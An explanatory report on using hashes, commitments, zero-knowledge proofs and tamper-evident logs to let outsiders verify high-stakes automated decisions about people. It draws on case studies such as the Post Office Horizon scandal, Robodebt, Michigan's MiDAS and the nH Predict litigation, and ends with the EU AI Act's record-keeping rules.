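# Cryptographic verification of high-stakes AI decisions about people

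## What is there to check when an AI system decides about a person?

Cryptographic verification of AI decisions uses mathematical proofs, digital seals and special hardware to let outsiders check how an organisation's AI system handled a case. It is meant to give them evidence so that they don't have to take the organisation's word, even when the software is a trade secret and the case file is private. It is needed because public agencies and companies use AI to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job or a medical treatment, and someone who is refused usually cannot see which system produced the refusal or what information went in. In this report, the operator is the agency or company that uses the system, the person concerned is the person it decides about, and the decision record is the stored account of one decision, with its inputs, model version, output, human action and time.

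### A refused claim, from file to letter

Imagine a benefits agency that decides 2 million claims a year, about 8,000 every working day. An outside vendor supplies a language model and runs it on the vendor's own computers. The model reads each case file and proposes a decision. A warehouse worker with a spinal injury applies for a disability payment, and the agency refuses the claim.

The refusal begins with source data. The claimant fills in a form, a family doctor writes a report, a hospital sends its findings and the tax office supplies last year's earnings. The agency's software turns these papers into text and passes them to the model with standing instructions on the eligibility rules. The model returns a short assessment that the claimant can do seated work for six hours a day, so the claim should fail. An official opens the case, finds the proposal at the top of the screen and approves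 it. Another program drafts the letter, which states that the medical evidence does not show a sufficient limitation. The claimant has seen only the form and the letter.

If the claimant appeals, the agency will produce the decision record and ask a tribunal to rely on it. Seven different claims are then at issue, and evidence for one may not support the next.

1. The record is unaltered. A clerk who spotted a mistake after the appeal came in could have tidied the file.
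2. No record is missing. The agency might have run the case twice, got two different answers and kept one.
3. The stated model ran. The agency may have approved one version while the vendor had quietly moved to a cheaper one.
4. The model ran on the stated inputs. The archive holds the whole hospital report, but the scanner may have dropped page two on the way to the model.
5. The model has a stated property, such as fairness: for instance, it treats men and women with the same limitations alike.
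6. The inputs are true. The earnings figure could belong to somebody else with the same name.
7. The decision is right. On the true facts and the law, the claimant is not entitled to the payment.

### What the basic tools do

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. If someone changes one digit of the claimant's earnings, the file's hash changes too, and no one can feasibly find two files with the same hash. But a hash does not reliably hide the data. If the outcome of a claim is either "grant" or "refuse", an outsider can compute both hashes and see which one matches the published one. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to data, such as a case file or a model's weights (the numbers set during training), without revealing the data. It usually does this by mixing in a secret random number.

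A digital signature is a code that shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved particular data. The official's signature on the refusal is evidence that someone with the official's key approved it, but it does not show that the official read the file.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the hidden data. The agency could prove that the claimant's earnings exceed a legal limit without revealing the figure. Such a proof is useful only if it is sound, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. The UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation recommends the technique for audits in which the auditor should not see all the underlying information, and notes that it can show that an output came from a correct analysis of sensitive data. The most relevant kind here is the SNARK, a short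 proof that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without exchanging messages with its author.

Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the chip's maker instead of the agency.

Operators can combine these parts, for example into a tamper-evident log, a list of records that lets outsiders detect later alteration or removal but cannot prevent either. An inspector can also do spot checks, which means rerunning a sample of cases, without most of the cryptography. The table matches the tools to the seven claims.

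| Claim | Tools that bear on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Hash, digital signature, tamper-evident log | Whether the record was accurate to begin with |
| No record is missing | Tamper-evident log, with receipts for the persons concerned | Cases that the operator never logged |
| The stated model ran | Commitment to the model with a zero-knowledge proof; attestation; spot checks | Whether the model is any good |
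| It ran on the stated inputs | Commitment to the inputs with the same proof or attestation | Whether the file was complete |
| The model has a stated property | Zero-knowledge proof about the committed model; outside tests | Whether it is the property that matters |
| The inputs are true | Only indirectly: signatures from whoever supplied the data | Mistakes and lies at the source |
| The decision is right | None directly | The judgement itself |

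Tax data show why the entry for true inputs reads "only indirectly". Agencies use tax records to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. *zkTax* (2023) describes a system that lets people prove statements about their tax records while keeping the rest private. It combines zero-knowledge proofs with public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures. The claimant could use something like it to show the benefits agency that last year's earnings fell below the limit. But the proof would cover only the contents of the tax return, which the filer has declared to be true to the best of their knowledge.

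The last row is empty for a different reason. Whether six hours of seated work a day amounts to being able to work is a question of law and medicine, and no agreed computation answers it, so there is no result for a proof to certify. The tools can still help a tribunal by establishing the model's input and output before anyone argues about whether the output was correct.

### Procedural regularity

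Much of the thinking behind this approach goes back to a law review article by computer scientists and legal and policy scholars. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, contrary to the dominant view in the legal literature that transparency would make automated decisions accountable.

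They called disclosing the code insufficient for several reasons. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Machine learning makes this harder because the code shows only how the system learns, not the rule it extracted from its data. Some systems change after every case, so a published rule may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. Even someone who has the code may not know whether the operator actually used it. In the United States, for example, officials in many places ran updated, uncertified software for electronic voting where the law required a certified version, because they wanted new functions or bug fixes.

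Publication can also do harm. Tax cheats who know the warning signs that trigger an audit will avoid them, lenders have trade secrets, and medical and financial files are private by law. Kroll and colleagues did not think that outside audits, in which a tester varies the inputs and watches the outputs, could make up for the limits of publication. They counted such audits among the weakest methods computer scientists have for understanding a system. Leaving each person to audit the decision about them is also weak, because nobody complains about a departure from the rules in their own favour, and discrimination shows up only across many cases.

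The claim that publication is unnecessary rests on what they proposed to check instead. Procedural regularity is the property that every case was decided under the same rule, fixed in advance. They traced it to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which rules must apply generally and not target individuals, and they broke it down into four guarantees:

- the operator used the same policy for each decision;
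- it fully specified and recorded that policy before it knew whom the decisions would concern;
- anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- no interested party controls any random choice that the decision involves.

An operator can give all four guarantees while the policy stays secret. The protocol runs as follows.

1. Well before the first case, the operator commits to its decision policy, in practice the software that carries it out. It publishes this commitment, A, in a place that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
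2. For each case, the operator makes a commitment, B, to the inputs.
3. It applies the policy and makes a commitment, C, to the outcome.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the policy in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C. It publishes the proof or sends it to the person concerned along with the result.
5. Anyone who receives the proof can check it, and can also check that A is the same from one case to the next.
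6. If someone challenges the outcome, a court can order the operator to open the commitments: to hand over the policy, the inputs and the outcome, with the keys that match them to the published values.

The early date in step 1 matters because a general rule can still be written to target one person. A corrupt tax authority could guess what a particular return will contain and write its audit criteria to match. Giving extra weight to a certain postcode, sex and month of birth may be enough to single somebody out.

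Step 4 addresses a weakness of commitments used alone. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, and an operator can seal nonsense inside or later refuse to open it. A court would then know that the operator had misbehaved and could assume the worst about the contents, much as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence, but it would not know what had happened in the case. With the proof, the public learns at the time of the decision that the three commitments are consistent with one another.

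If a program draws random numbers, its operator can rerun it until it gives the answer the operator wants, and a computer can try thousands of draws in minutes. The remedy is to derive every random choice from one recorded number, called the seed, and to prevent the operator from choosing it. Kroll and colleagues suggest making the seed by mixing a value from a trusted outside source, a value the operator committed to long before, and an identifier the operator cannot change, such as a social security number. The applicant could also add a number on the form. The operator might still reorder the cases to give favourable draws to the people it prefers, so it may have to commit to the order as well. The benefits agency faces the same problem because language models commonly choose their words partly at random. If the agency does not fix the seed, it can run the warehouse worker's case five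 times and file the only refusal.

### The visa lottery as a test case

In the draft of the article, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) tried the protocol on the US diversity visa lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. The State Department had at first announced wrong results for the 2012 lottery, after programming errors and lax management. The department's software took random numbers from the operating system, so rerunning it could not reproduce a draw. The department could not publish the list of entrants, because applicants do not want it known that they applied and some people suspected that winners had secretly worked for the American government.

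In the redesign, the department publishes commitments to its source code and to all the applicant data the draw uses, long before the draw. The seed combines a value from a public ceremony or independent organisations with one that the department fixed beforehand. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed code, run on the committed applications, gives the announced winners. An oversight body separately checks whether the code does what the statute requires.

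Kroll and colleagues point out in a footnote that the scheme would still let the department enter applicants who do not exist and, if one of them won, give the place to whomever it liked. The proof would be valid because it covers only the list of entries, not how they got there. Preventing this requires additional methods from research on secure voting.

They also concede that the approach is harder to apply to machine learning. Unlike a visa lottery, which follows a rule that Congress wrote, a trained model follows a rule learned from examples. Before anyone can certify that rule, policymakers have to say which of its properties they care about. Some properties are easy to state, for example that an applicant's credit score would be the same if the applicant's sex were reversed, and a proof can cover a test of that kind along with the decision. Others, such as a general duty not to discriminate,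 are much harder to define.

The benefits agency's Commitment A would cover the model's weights, the standing instructions and the surrounding software. If a tribunal ordered the agency to open it, the tribunal would receive billions of numbers and in practice could not work out the model's policy from them. It could establish that the same numbers had produced every proposal that year, which would help protect a claimant from being singled out. But it would still know little about why this claimant lost. The proof would also cover only the steps up to the model's proposal. The official's response to that proposal is a human act, recorded at most by a signature.

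The article is explicit that procedural regularity is not meant to make a rule good. Kroll explained this limit in a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*. Computer scientists like to begin with an exact specification and then verify that a program meets it, but legislators often leave laws ambiguous because they could not have agreed on anything more precise, and people argue afterwards about what the law allows. The cryptography is meant to provide reliable evidence for those arguments. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) divides the work the same way for current AI systems. The operator proves that an approved model produced a given output from approved input, and auditors assess what that means under the applicable rules.

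### Secret laws and sealed orders

Two later designs applied these ideas to areas of government that are normally secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers the case in which the rule itself is classified, as some American national security law has been since 2001. In its scheme, an agency commits to its records and the rules that govern them, then publishes SNARKs showing that the records obey the rules. The public can audit the agency without seeing either. No one can back-date an entry, and an agency that deletes a record has to account for the deletion. One variant makes an agency pay a fee when a record shows a violation, without disclosing the record's contents. The scheme can run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, so the public does not have to trust the government's own ledger.

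The benefits agency might want something similar for its fraud checks, which stop being useful once claimants know them. But this would provide only limited assurance, because an agency can prove that it followed a secret rule even if the rule is outrageous. Someone with the authority to read the rule would still have to do so.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built and measured a system for court-ordered surveillance. Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, investigators ask a judge for an order and then present it to a technology company, which hands over a user's data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016. Judges often seal the orders, companies may not tell the user, and courts forget to lift seals that have expired. A federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, had proposed attaching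 a public cover sheet to each sealed order. The system replaces the sheet of paper with entries in a public ledger to which participants can add but from which they cannot delete:

- the judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires;
- the investigating agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge argument (for present purposes, a proof) that the request matches an order;
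- the company posts a commitment to its response, with an argument that it handed over only what the order and the request covered.

When the seal expires, the public can ask the judge to open the commitment. The design treats courts as honest but forgetful, and agencies and companies as potentially malicious. This suspicion is reasonable, since in 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

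An agency can adjust how much the arguments reveal. It can prove that the email address in its request matches the one in a particular order or, if that would reveal which judge was involved, that it matches the one in one of as many as a thousand orders. For nationwide statistics, the courts use multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Calculating a total across 1,000 simulated judges, slightly more than the federal judiciary has, took less than 20 seconds. Each zero-knowledge argument was 287 bytes, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, and took at most about a third of a second to check.

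These figures show that the method was practical for courts in 2018. They are weak evidence about AI, because the method was used to prove only that two short pieces of text, of at most 1,232 bytes, were identical. Proving that a language model turned a case file into a refusal takes vastly more computation. The system was also not in use when its designers presented it. In the announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018), Smith called it a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt it.

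Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can by itself ensure that log entries match real events. Their system relies partly on the participants watching each other. If an agency commits to one request and sends the company another, the company can see the mismatch and report it to the judge. If the two collude, and post nothing or post consistent false entries, the ledger won't reveal it. The collusion can then be detected only when the data are used as evidence in a trial and a judge asks for the paperwork.

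In the benefits case, the claimant is in the same position as the company but can see less. The claimant has the letter and could compare it with a logged outcome, but can't check the file that the model read in the same way. If the agency gave the model a hospital report without its second page, and committed to that same incomplete file, the proof would be valid and the claimant would not notice the missing page until somebody opened the commitment. The only other party that handled the file is the vendor, which depends on the agency for its contract.

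## Which decisions call for a record that outsiders can check?

The warehouse worker's refusal is an invented example. Courts and public inquiries have examined real computer systems that wrongly deprived thousands of people of their money, jobs or liberty, and for each one we can ask which of the seven claims was false. Most of these systems were accounting programs or fixed formulas, not AI. They are still useful evidence because the people they harmed were in much the same position as the claimant. An organisation acted on a computer's output, and those people had no good way to find out how the computer had arrived at it.

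### Disputes about what the computer did

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to make up cash shortfalls, and from about 2000 Horizon showed shortfalls that many of them could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money, ended contracts and brought criminal charges. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. According to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) describes harm to thousands of subpostmasters and links the scandal to at least 13 suicides.

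When a group of subpostmasters sued, the Post Office told the High Court that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls, and it counterclaimed for damages, including for fraud. LexisNexis' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the court found numerous issues with the system and ruled for the subpostmasters in December 2019. According to a document in the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Fujitsu could alter and delete transaction data, install fixes that might change a branch's accounts, and rebuild a branch's data, all without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could edit the accounts remotely.

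Subpostmasters could print reports in their branches, but Fujitsu held the fuller data. One subpostmaster, Pamela Stubbs, had a good record going back more than two decades. In an earlier judgment in the same litigation, the High Court described "numerous and concerted attempts" to work out how the shortfalls at her branch could have arisen. Some Post Office staff had tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu on her behalf, but the Post Office called none of them as witnesses.

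Nobody could therefore safely claim that the record was unaltered. A tamper-evident log, with copies of its root held by the subpostmasters, would have exposed each remote change and contradicted the Post Office's denial. It would have helped much less with bugs, because if Horizon entered a transaction twice, the log would have preserved both entries. A subpostmaster would at least have had a fixed list to compare with the branch's receipts, but a court might also have given a false account more weight because it came from a tamper-evident log.

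In Houston, by contrast, nobody established that any particular score was wrong. From 2011 to 2015 the city's school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compares the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that the result, divided by its standard error, put each teacher in one of five bands. A teacher at -1.99 was "below" average and one at -2.01 was "well below", although the difference was meaningless. In some of those years, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

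The teachers' union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts had ended over low scores, and the district approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove. These teachers could obtain a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. SAS withheld its formulas and code from both the teachers and the district. The district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. An expert for the teachers had far more access than they did and still could not reproduce the results. Correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would have cost the district another fee and might have changed everyone else's score. A teacher therefore needed the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

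The judge defined an accurate score as one that properly working software had calculated from the right data using the vendor's own method. This is nearly the same as the two claims that the stated model ran and that it ran on the stated inputs. As precedent, the judge cited an appeals court decision that overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers over drug tests, because the laboratory's samples no longer existed and the men could not have them retested. The judge held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores themselves, and let that part of the case go forward. Education Week (2017) covered the settlement that followed. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

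Provable inference fits this dispute well. SAS could have committed to its program and the district to every test score, and a zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the program produced the ratings from those scores, without anyone reading the code. Each teacher could then have checked her own pupils' scores, if the district had let her see them all. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as testing "on their own behalf". The Houston judge did not consider it, and the controllers in the earlier case had wanted a second laboratory, not a better guarantee from the first.

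### Disputes about the rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The program would assign A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights without work and calculate a debt. People had to disprove such debts, often with payslips several years old, and the letters they received did not make the averaging clear.

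When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at a total of at least A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

Suppose the agency had followed the protocol of Kroll and colleagues, with a published commitment to the averaging rule and a proof for each case. Every proof would have been valid. The tax totals were generally genuine, and the program worked as its designers intended and applied one rule to everybody. But the rule was unlawful and the decisions were wrong, so the proofs would have shown only that the agency had applied an unlawful rule faithfully. A plain list of the fortnightly figures in the letter would have helped the student more than any proof.

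Michigan's unemployment agency applied a bad rule with no people involved. In October 2013 its new system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically, and it also went through six years of old claims, some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that the program treated not answering an online questionnaire in time as grounds for finding fraud.

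Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud accusations made under MiDAS against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them, or about 53,000, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That rate is hardly more reassuring than the better-known error rate of 93%, but it is a better guide to the whole programme. The 93% came from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

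Many of the accused had no usable record at all. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. As in Australia, the false claim was that the decisions were right, and a proof that MiDAS had run as designed would not have tested that claim. The part of the decision record that covers human action would have helped, because an outside auditor who could count the entries would have noticed within months that tens of thousands of fraud findings lacked an official's signature.

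In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority made parents repay their whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or missing contributions. It treated many of them as fraudsters. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised more. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials examined, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received a high-risk file did not learn why the model had picked it. Some parents who asked for their own files got pages of blacked-out text.

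Two claims were false here: that the model treated similar applicants alike, and that the decisions were right. Mathematics could have helped with the first, since an operator can prove that a score would stay the same if the applicant's nationality were different. But the authority had chosen nationality as an indicator, so someone would have had to demand that proof from it. No such proof would have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule, a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

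Checkable records are directly relevant to Horizon and Houston, where the two sides either disagreed about what a computer had done or could not find out. They are only slightly relevant to Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule, where the computer did what its owners wanted. This is a weak result for the technology, but the sample is biased toward cases where journalists, lawyers or officials eventually got the facts. It would not include an operator that changed records or swapped models without leaving a trace.

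### A dispute still in court

The litigation over nH Predict raises the question of whether a human decided at all, which the older cases hardly touch. The program belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

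They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, although its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the program a care support tool. It says the company's care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and similar staff, may approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who review each patient's clinical information.

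The number of people harmed is unknown. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for all denials, though headlines have reported it as one. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict. That is consistent with the patients' account, but a stricter policy applied by doctors would also have raised the rate.

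In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI review board's records and documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The order does not cover the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The patients will therefore be unable to rerun the program.

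No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September the court postponed a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so this timetable may have slipped.

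A record fixed at the time could help resolve this if it showed when the prediction appeared, when a physician opened the file and when that physician signed the denial. Proof that nH Predict calculated 19 days correctly would not help. Potter reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. A signature cannot show that a doctor thought about a case, but if the time stamps on thousands of signed records showed doctors stopping care on the predicted day, within seconds of opening the file, a court could conclude that they had no time to consider the cases. The complaint in a separate suit against the insurer Cigna alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

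### Six criteria

How much checking a decision warrants depends on how severe a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) concerned people whose property the state had seized without due process. Michigan refunded $20.8 million, but a refund does not make up for a lost home or a bankruptcy. Lokken's estate may one day win damages, but it is too late for him to receive the care.

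Tamper evidence protects people against an operator that has both a motive to alter the record and the ability to do so. The Post Office had money and its reputation at stake. Williams, quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), found that senior people there knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Post Office's own supplier held the only full record. Michigan's agency also had a financial motive. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and every fraud finding promised revenue. Nobody has shown that the agency tampered with files, and it had no need to, because so few of the accused were in a position to object.

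Secrecy of the model is another reason to require a record, and it matters more when a human can't redo the decision. A secret formula does limited damage if an independent official can decide the case afresh from the file, without the computer. Houston had no such fallback, because principals could not recalculate a score by hand and the district defined an ineffective teacher by the score. In Robodebt, a person could redo the sum by hand from payslips. The disability claim falls between these two cases. A doctor can reassess the warehouse worker's back, but nobody can work through a language model's calculation to see why it proposed six hours of seated work.

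The need for a record that outsiders can check grows with the number of decisions. Private Medicare insurers, which cover older and disabled Americans, decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million of them. Patients appealed only about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, by the figures Potter cites. Each patient sees one letter, so only someone with a complete set of records can tell whether the decisions follow a pattern.

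Delay matters because memories fade and software changes. The Michigan suit began in 2015, and its settlement did not get final approval until January 2024. By then, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, lawyers had a list of only about 8,100 eligible people, out of about 40,000 whom the state acknowledged the system had accused. The list was short partly because the settlement covered only people whose assets the state had seized after a certain date. UnitedHealth needed an extra month to comply with the order of March 2026, which its lawyers said was because records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Vendors of language models replace their products far more often than every nine years. If the operator did not secure the record against changes and keep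 the model at the time of the decision, nobody can recreate them when a tribunal asks.

### Three tiers of need

A decision belongs in the high tier if a mistake would do grave or lasting harm, the operator has a reason to misreport what happened, and outsiders cannot redo the decision. For these decisions, outsiders should be able to check without the operator's help that the record is unaltered and complete, and that the stated model ran on the stated inputs. In the moderate tier, they need the same assurance about the record, but for the model, it is enough that an inspector can have it rerun on disputed or randomly chosen cases. In the low tier, the rule is public and the person concerned holds a signed copy of the record. High volume or a long delay can move a borderline decision up a tier.

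| Decision | What raises the need | What lowers it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare: fraud finding or loss of benefit based on a secret model | Loss of basic income; the agency gains money; disputes can come years later | An official may decide afresh on appeal | High |
| Welfare: entitlement under a published formula | High volume | The claimant can redo the sum | Low |
| Insurance: ending or refusing treatment | Health may suffer before an appeal; the insurer saves money | A doctor can review the file | High |
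| Asylum | A wrong return can be fatal; the state holds the file; the applicant may be abroad | An official interviews the applicant | High |
| Child protection: a model's score prompts an investigation or supports removal | Separation is hard to undo; the agency may want to revise the file after a tragedy | A court usually has to approve removal | High |
| Bail: secret risk score | Detention costs people jobs and homes | A judge decides | High |
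| Bail: published points score | Detention, as above | The defence can add up the points | Low |
| Medical triage | Harm can be fatal; a hospital may want to revise the record afterwards | A clinician sees the patient and can overrule the model | Moderate |
| Credit | Secret models; high volume | Another lender may say yes | Moderate |
| Hiring | High volume; applicants rarely learn the reason | The employer can reread the application | Moderate |

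The tiers depend on how the operator makes the decision, whereas statutory lists of high-risk uses go mainly by field. This matters in bail, where some scores are easier to check than others. The Public Safety Assessment, used by courts in many American states, adds up points for nine published factors such as age and past failures to appear. A defence lawyer who has the client's criminal history can check that score in minutes but cannot check a proprietary one this way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a proprietary score in sentencing because it did not determine the outcome. That reasoning, like the nH Predict case, depends on a fact about the human decision.

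Some of these placements are debatable. Triage is below the high tier, even though its mistakes can kill, because disputes after a death in an emergency department are usually about what the staff knew and whether the score was sensible. For those disputes, an unaltered record matters more than a proof of the calculation. Triage would belong in the high tier if a hospital let a secret model turn patients away with no clinician involved. Hiring would move up if many employers bought one vendor's model, because an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all of them, and applying elsewhere would no longer be a remedy.

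The tier for the warehouse worker's claim also depends on how officials handle it. The claim falls in the high tier if the official normally approves whatever the model proposes. If a second official decides every appeal from the original medical papers, without seeing the model's proposal, the moderate tier is enough.

### The case for doing less

One objection to cryptographic verification is that operators should avoid the need for it by using simple, published rules instead of secret models. An agency that uses a short published rule needs little more than a signed record, since anyone can apply the rule to the facts and compare the answer. Proofs of correct computation would add expense, and lawyers and claimants could misunderstand them. The objection is convincing wherever a simple rule works about as well as a secret model, and an operator that wants to use a secret model should have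 to show that a simple rule would not. The objection is weaker where publishing the rule would help people cheat, as with warning signs for fraud, or where the decision depends on reading long documents that no points system can capture.

Others would say that some decisions should not be automated at all, and the Houston case gives this view unexpected support. The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools, but their complaint that nobody could verify the calculation survived. If SAS had been able to supply a proof for each score, the district might have defeated that complaint too and kept dismissing teachers with a method whose value experts disputed. The judge's simpler remedy was for the agency to drop the policy if a secret algorithm cannot meet the minimum standard of due process, which would let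 the company keep its secret.

A legislature should decide whether to permit an automated decision before anyone asks how to verify it. In Michigan, having officials read the files or making sure that notices reached the accused would have prevented more harm than a perfect log. Checkable records are still needed when people make the decisions. In the Horizon cases, managers, prosecutors and juries made all the decisions, but they relied on accounts that somebody else could change.

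## What records does the law already require, and can the person concerned use them?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires operators to keep records of what certain AI systems do. It applies to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as a division by 26, so the Act would probably not have covered Horizon or Robodebt. A language model that proposes refusing a disability claim falls well within the definition.

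### Who has to keep logs, and of what

The logging duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly through a list in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, as well as systems for credit scoring, hiring, assessing asylum claims and triaging emergency patients. For private insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. A program like nH Predict, which does neither, therefore seems to fall outside the list unless the insurer is acting for a public authority. The list does not mention child protection.

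A provider can avoid the high-risk label by documenting that a listed system does only minor or preparatory work. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things like health or performance at work, so the benefits agency could not rely on it.

Under the Act, the agency is a deployer, and whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name is the provider. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the case of a hiring system built around another company's language model. The firm that builds the hiring system has to show that the system complies with the Act, but it may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If the benefits agency built its own system around a vendor's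 general-purpose model, it would be both deployer and provider and would have the same problem.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, but helping someone appeal is not one of the purposes it sets for these logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

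The Act specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition cameras. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the disability claim, so the agency could comply with a log that records errors and changes in performance but leaves out the model's proposal and how long the official looked at it.

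A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures there come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody really exercised, and a log of system events won't show them. This reading of the Act is ambitious, since the article never mentions such failures, but the paper correctly identifies the missing evidence. The patients suing UnitedHealth, for example, need to know what the physicians did after the program made its prediction.

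### Six months

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws can change this period, in particular data protection law, which limits how long anyone may hold personal data. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years.

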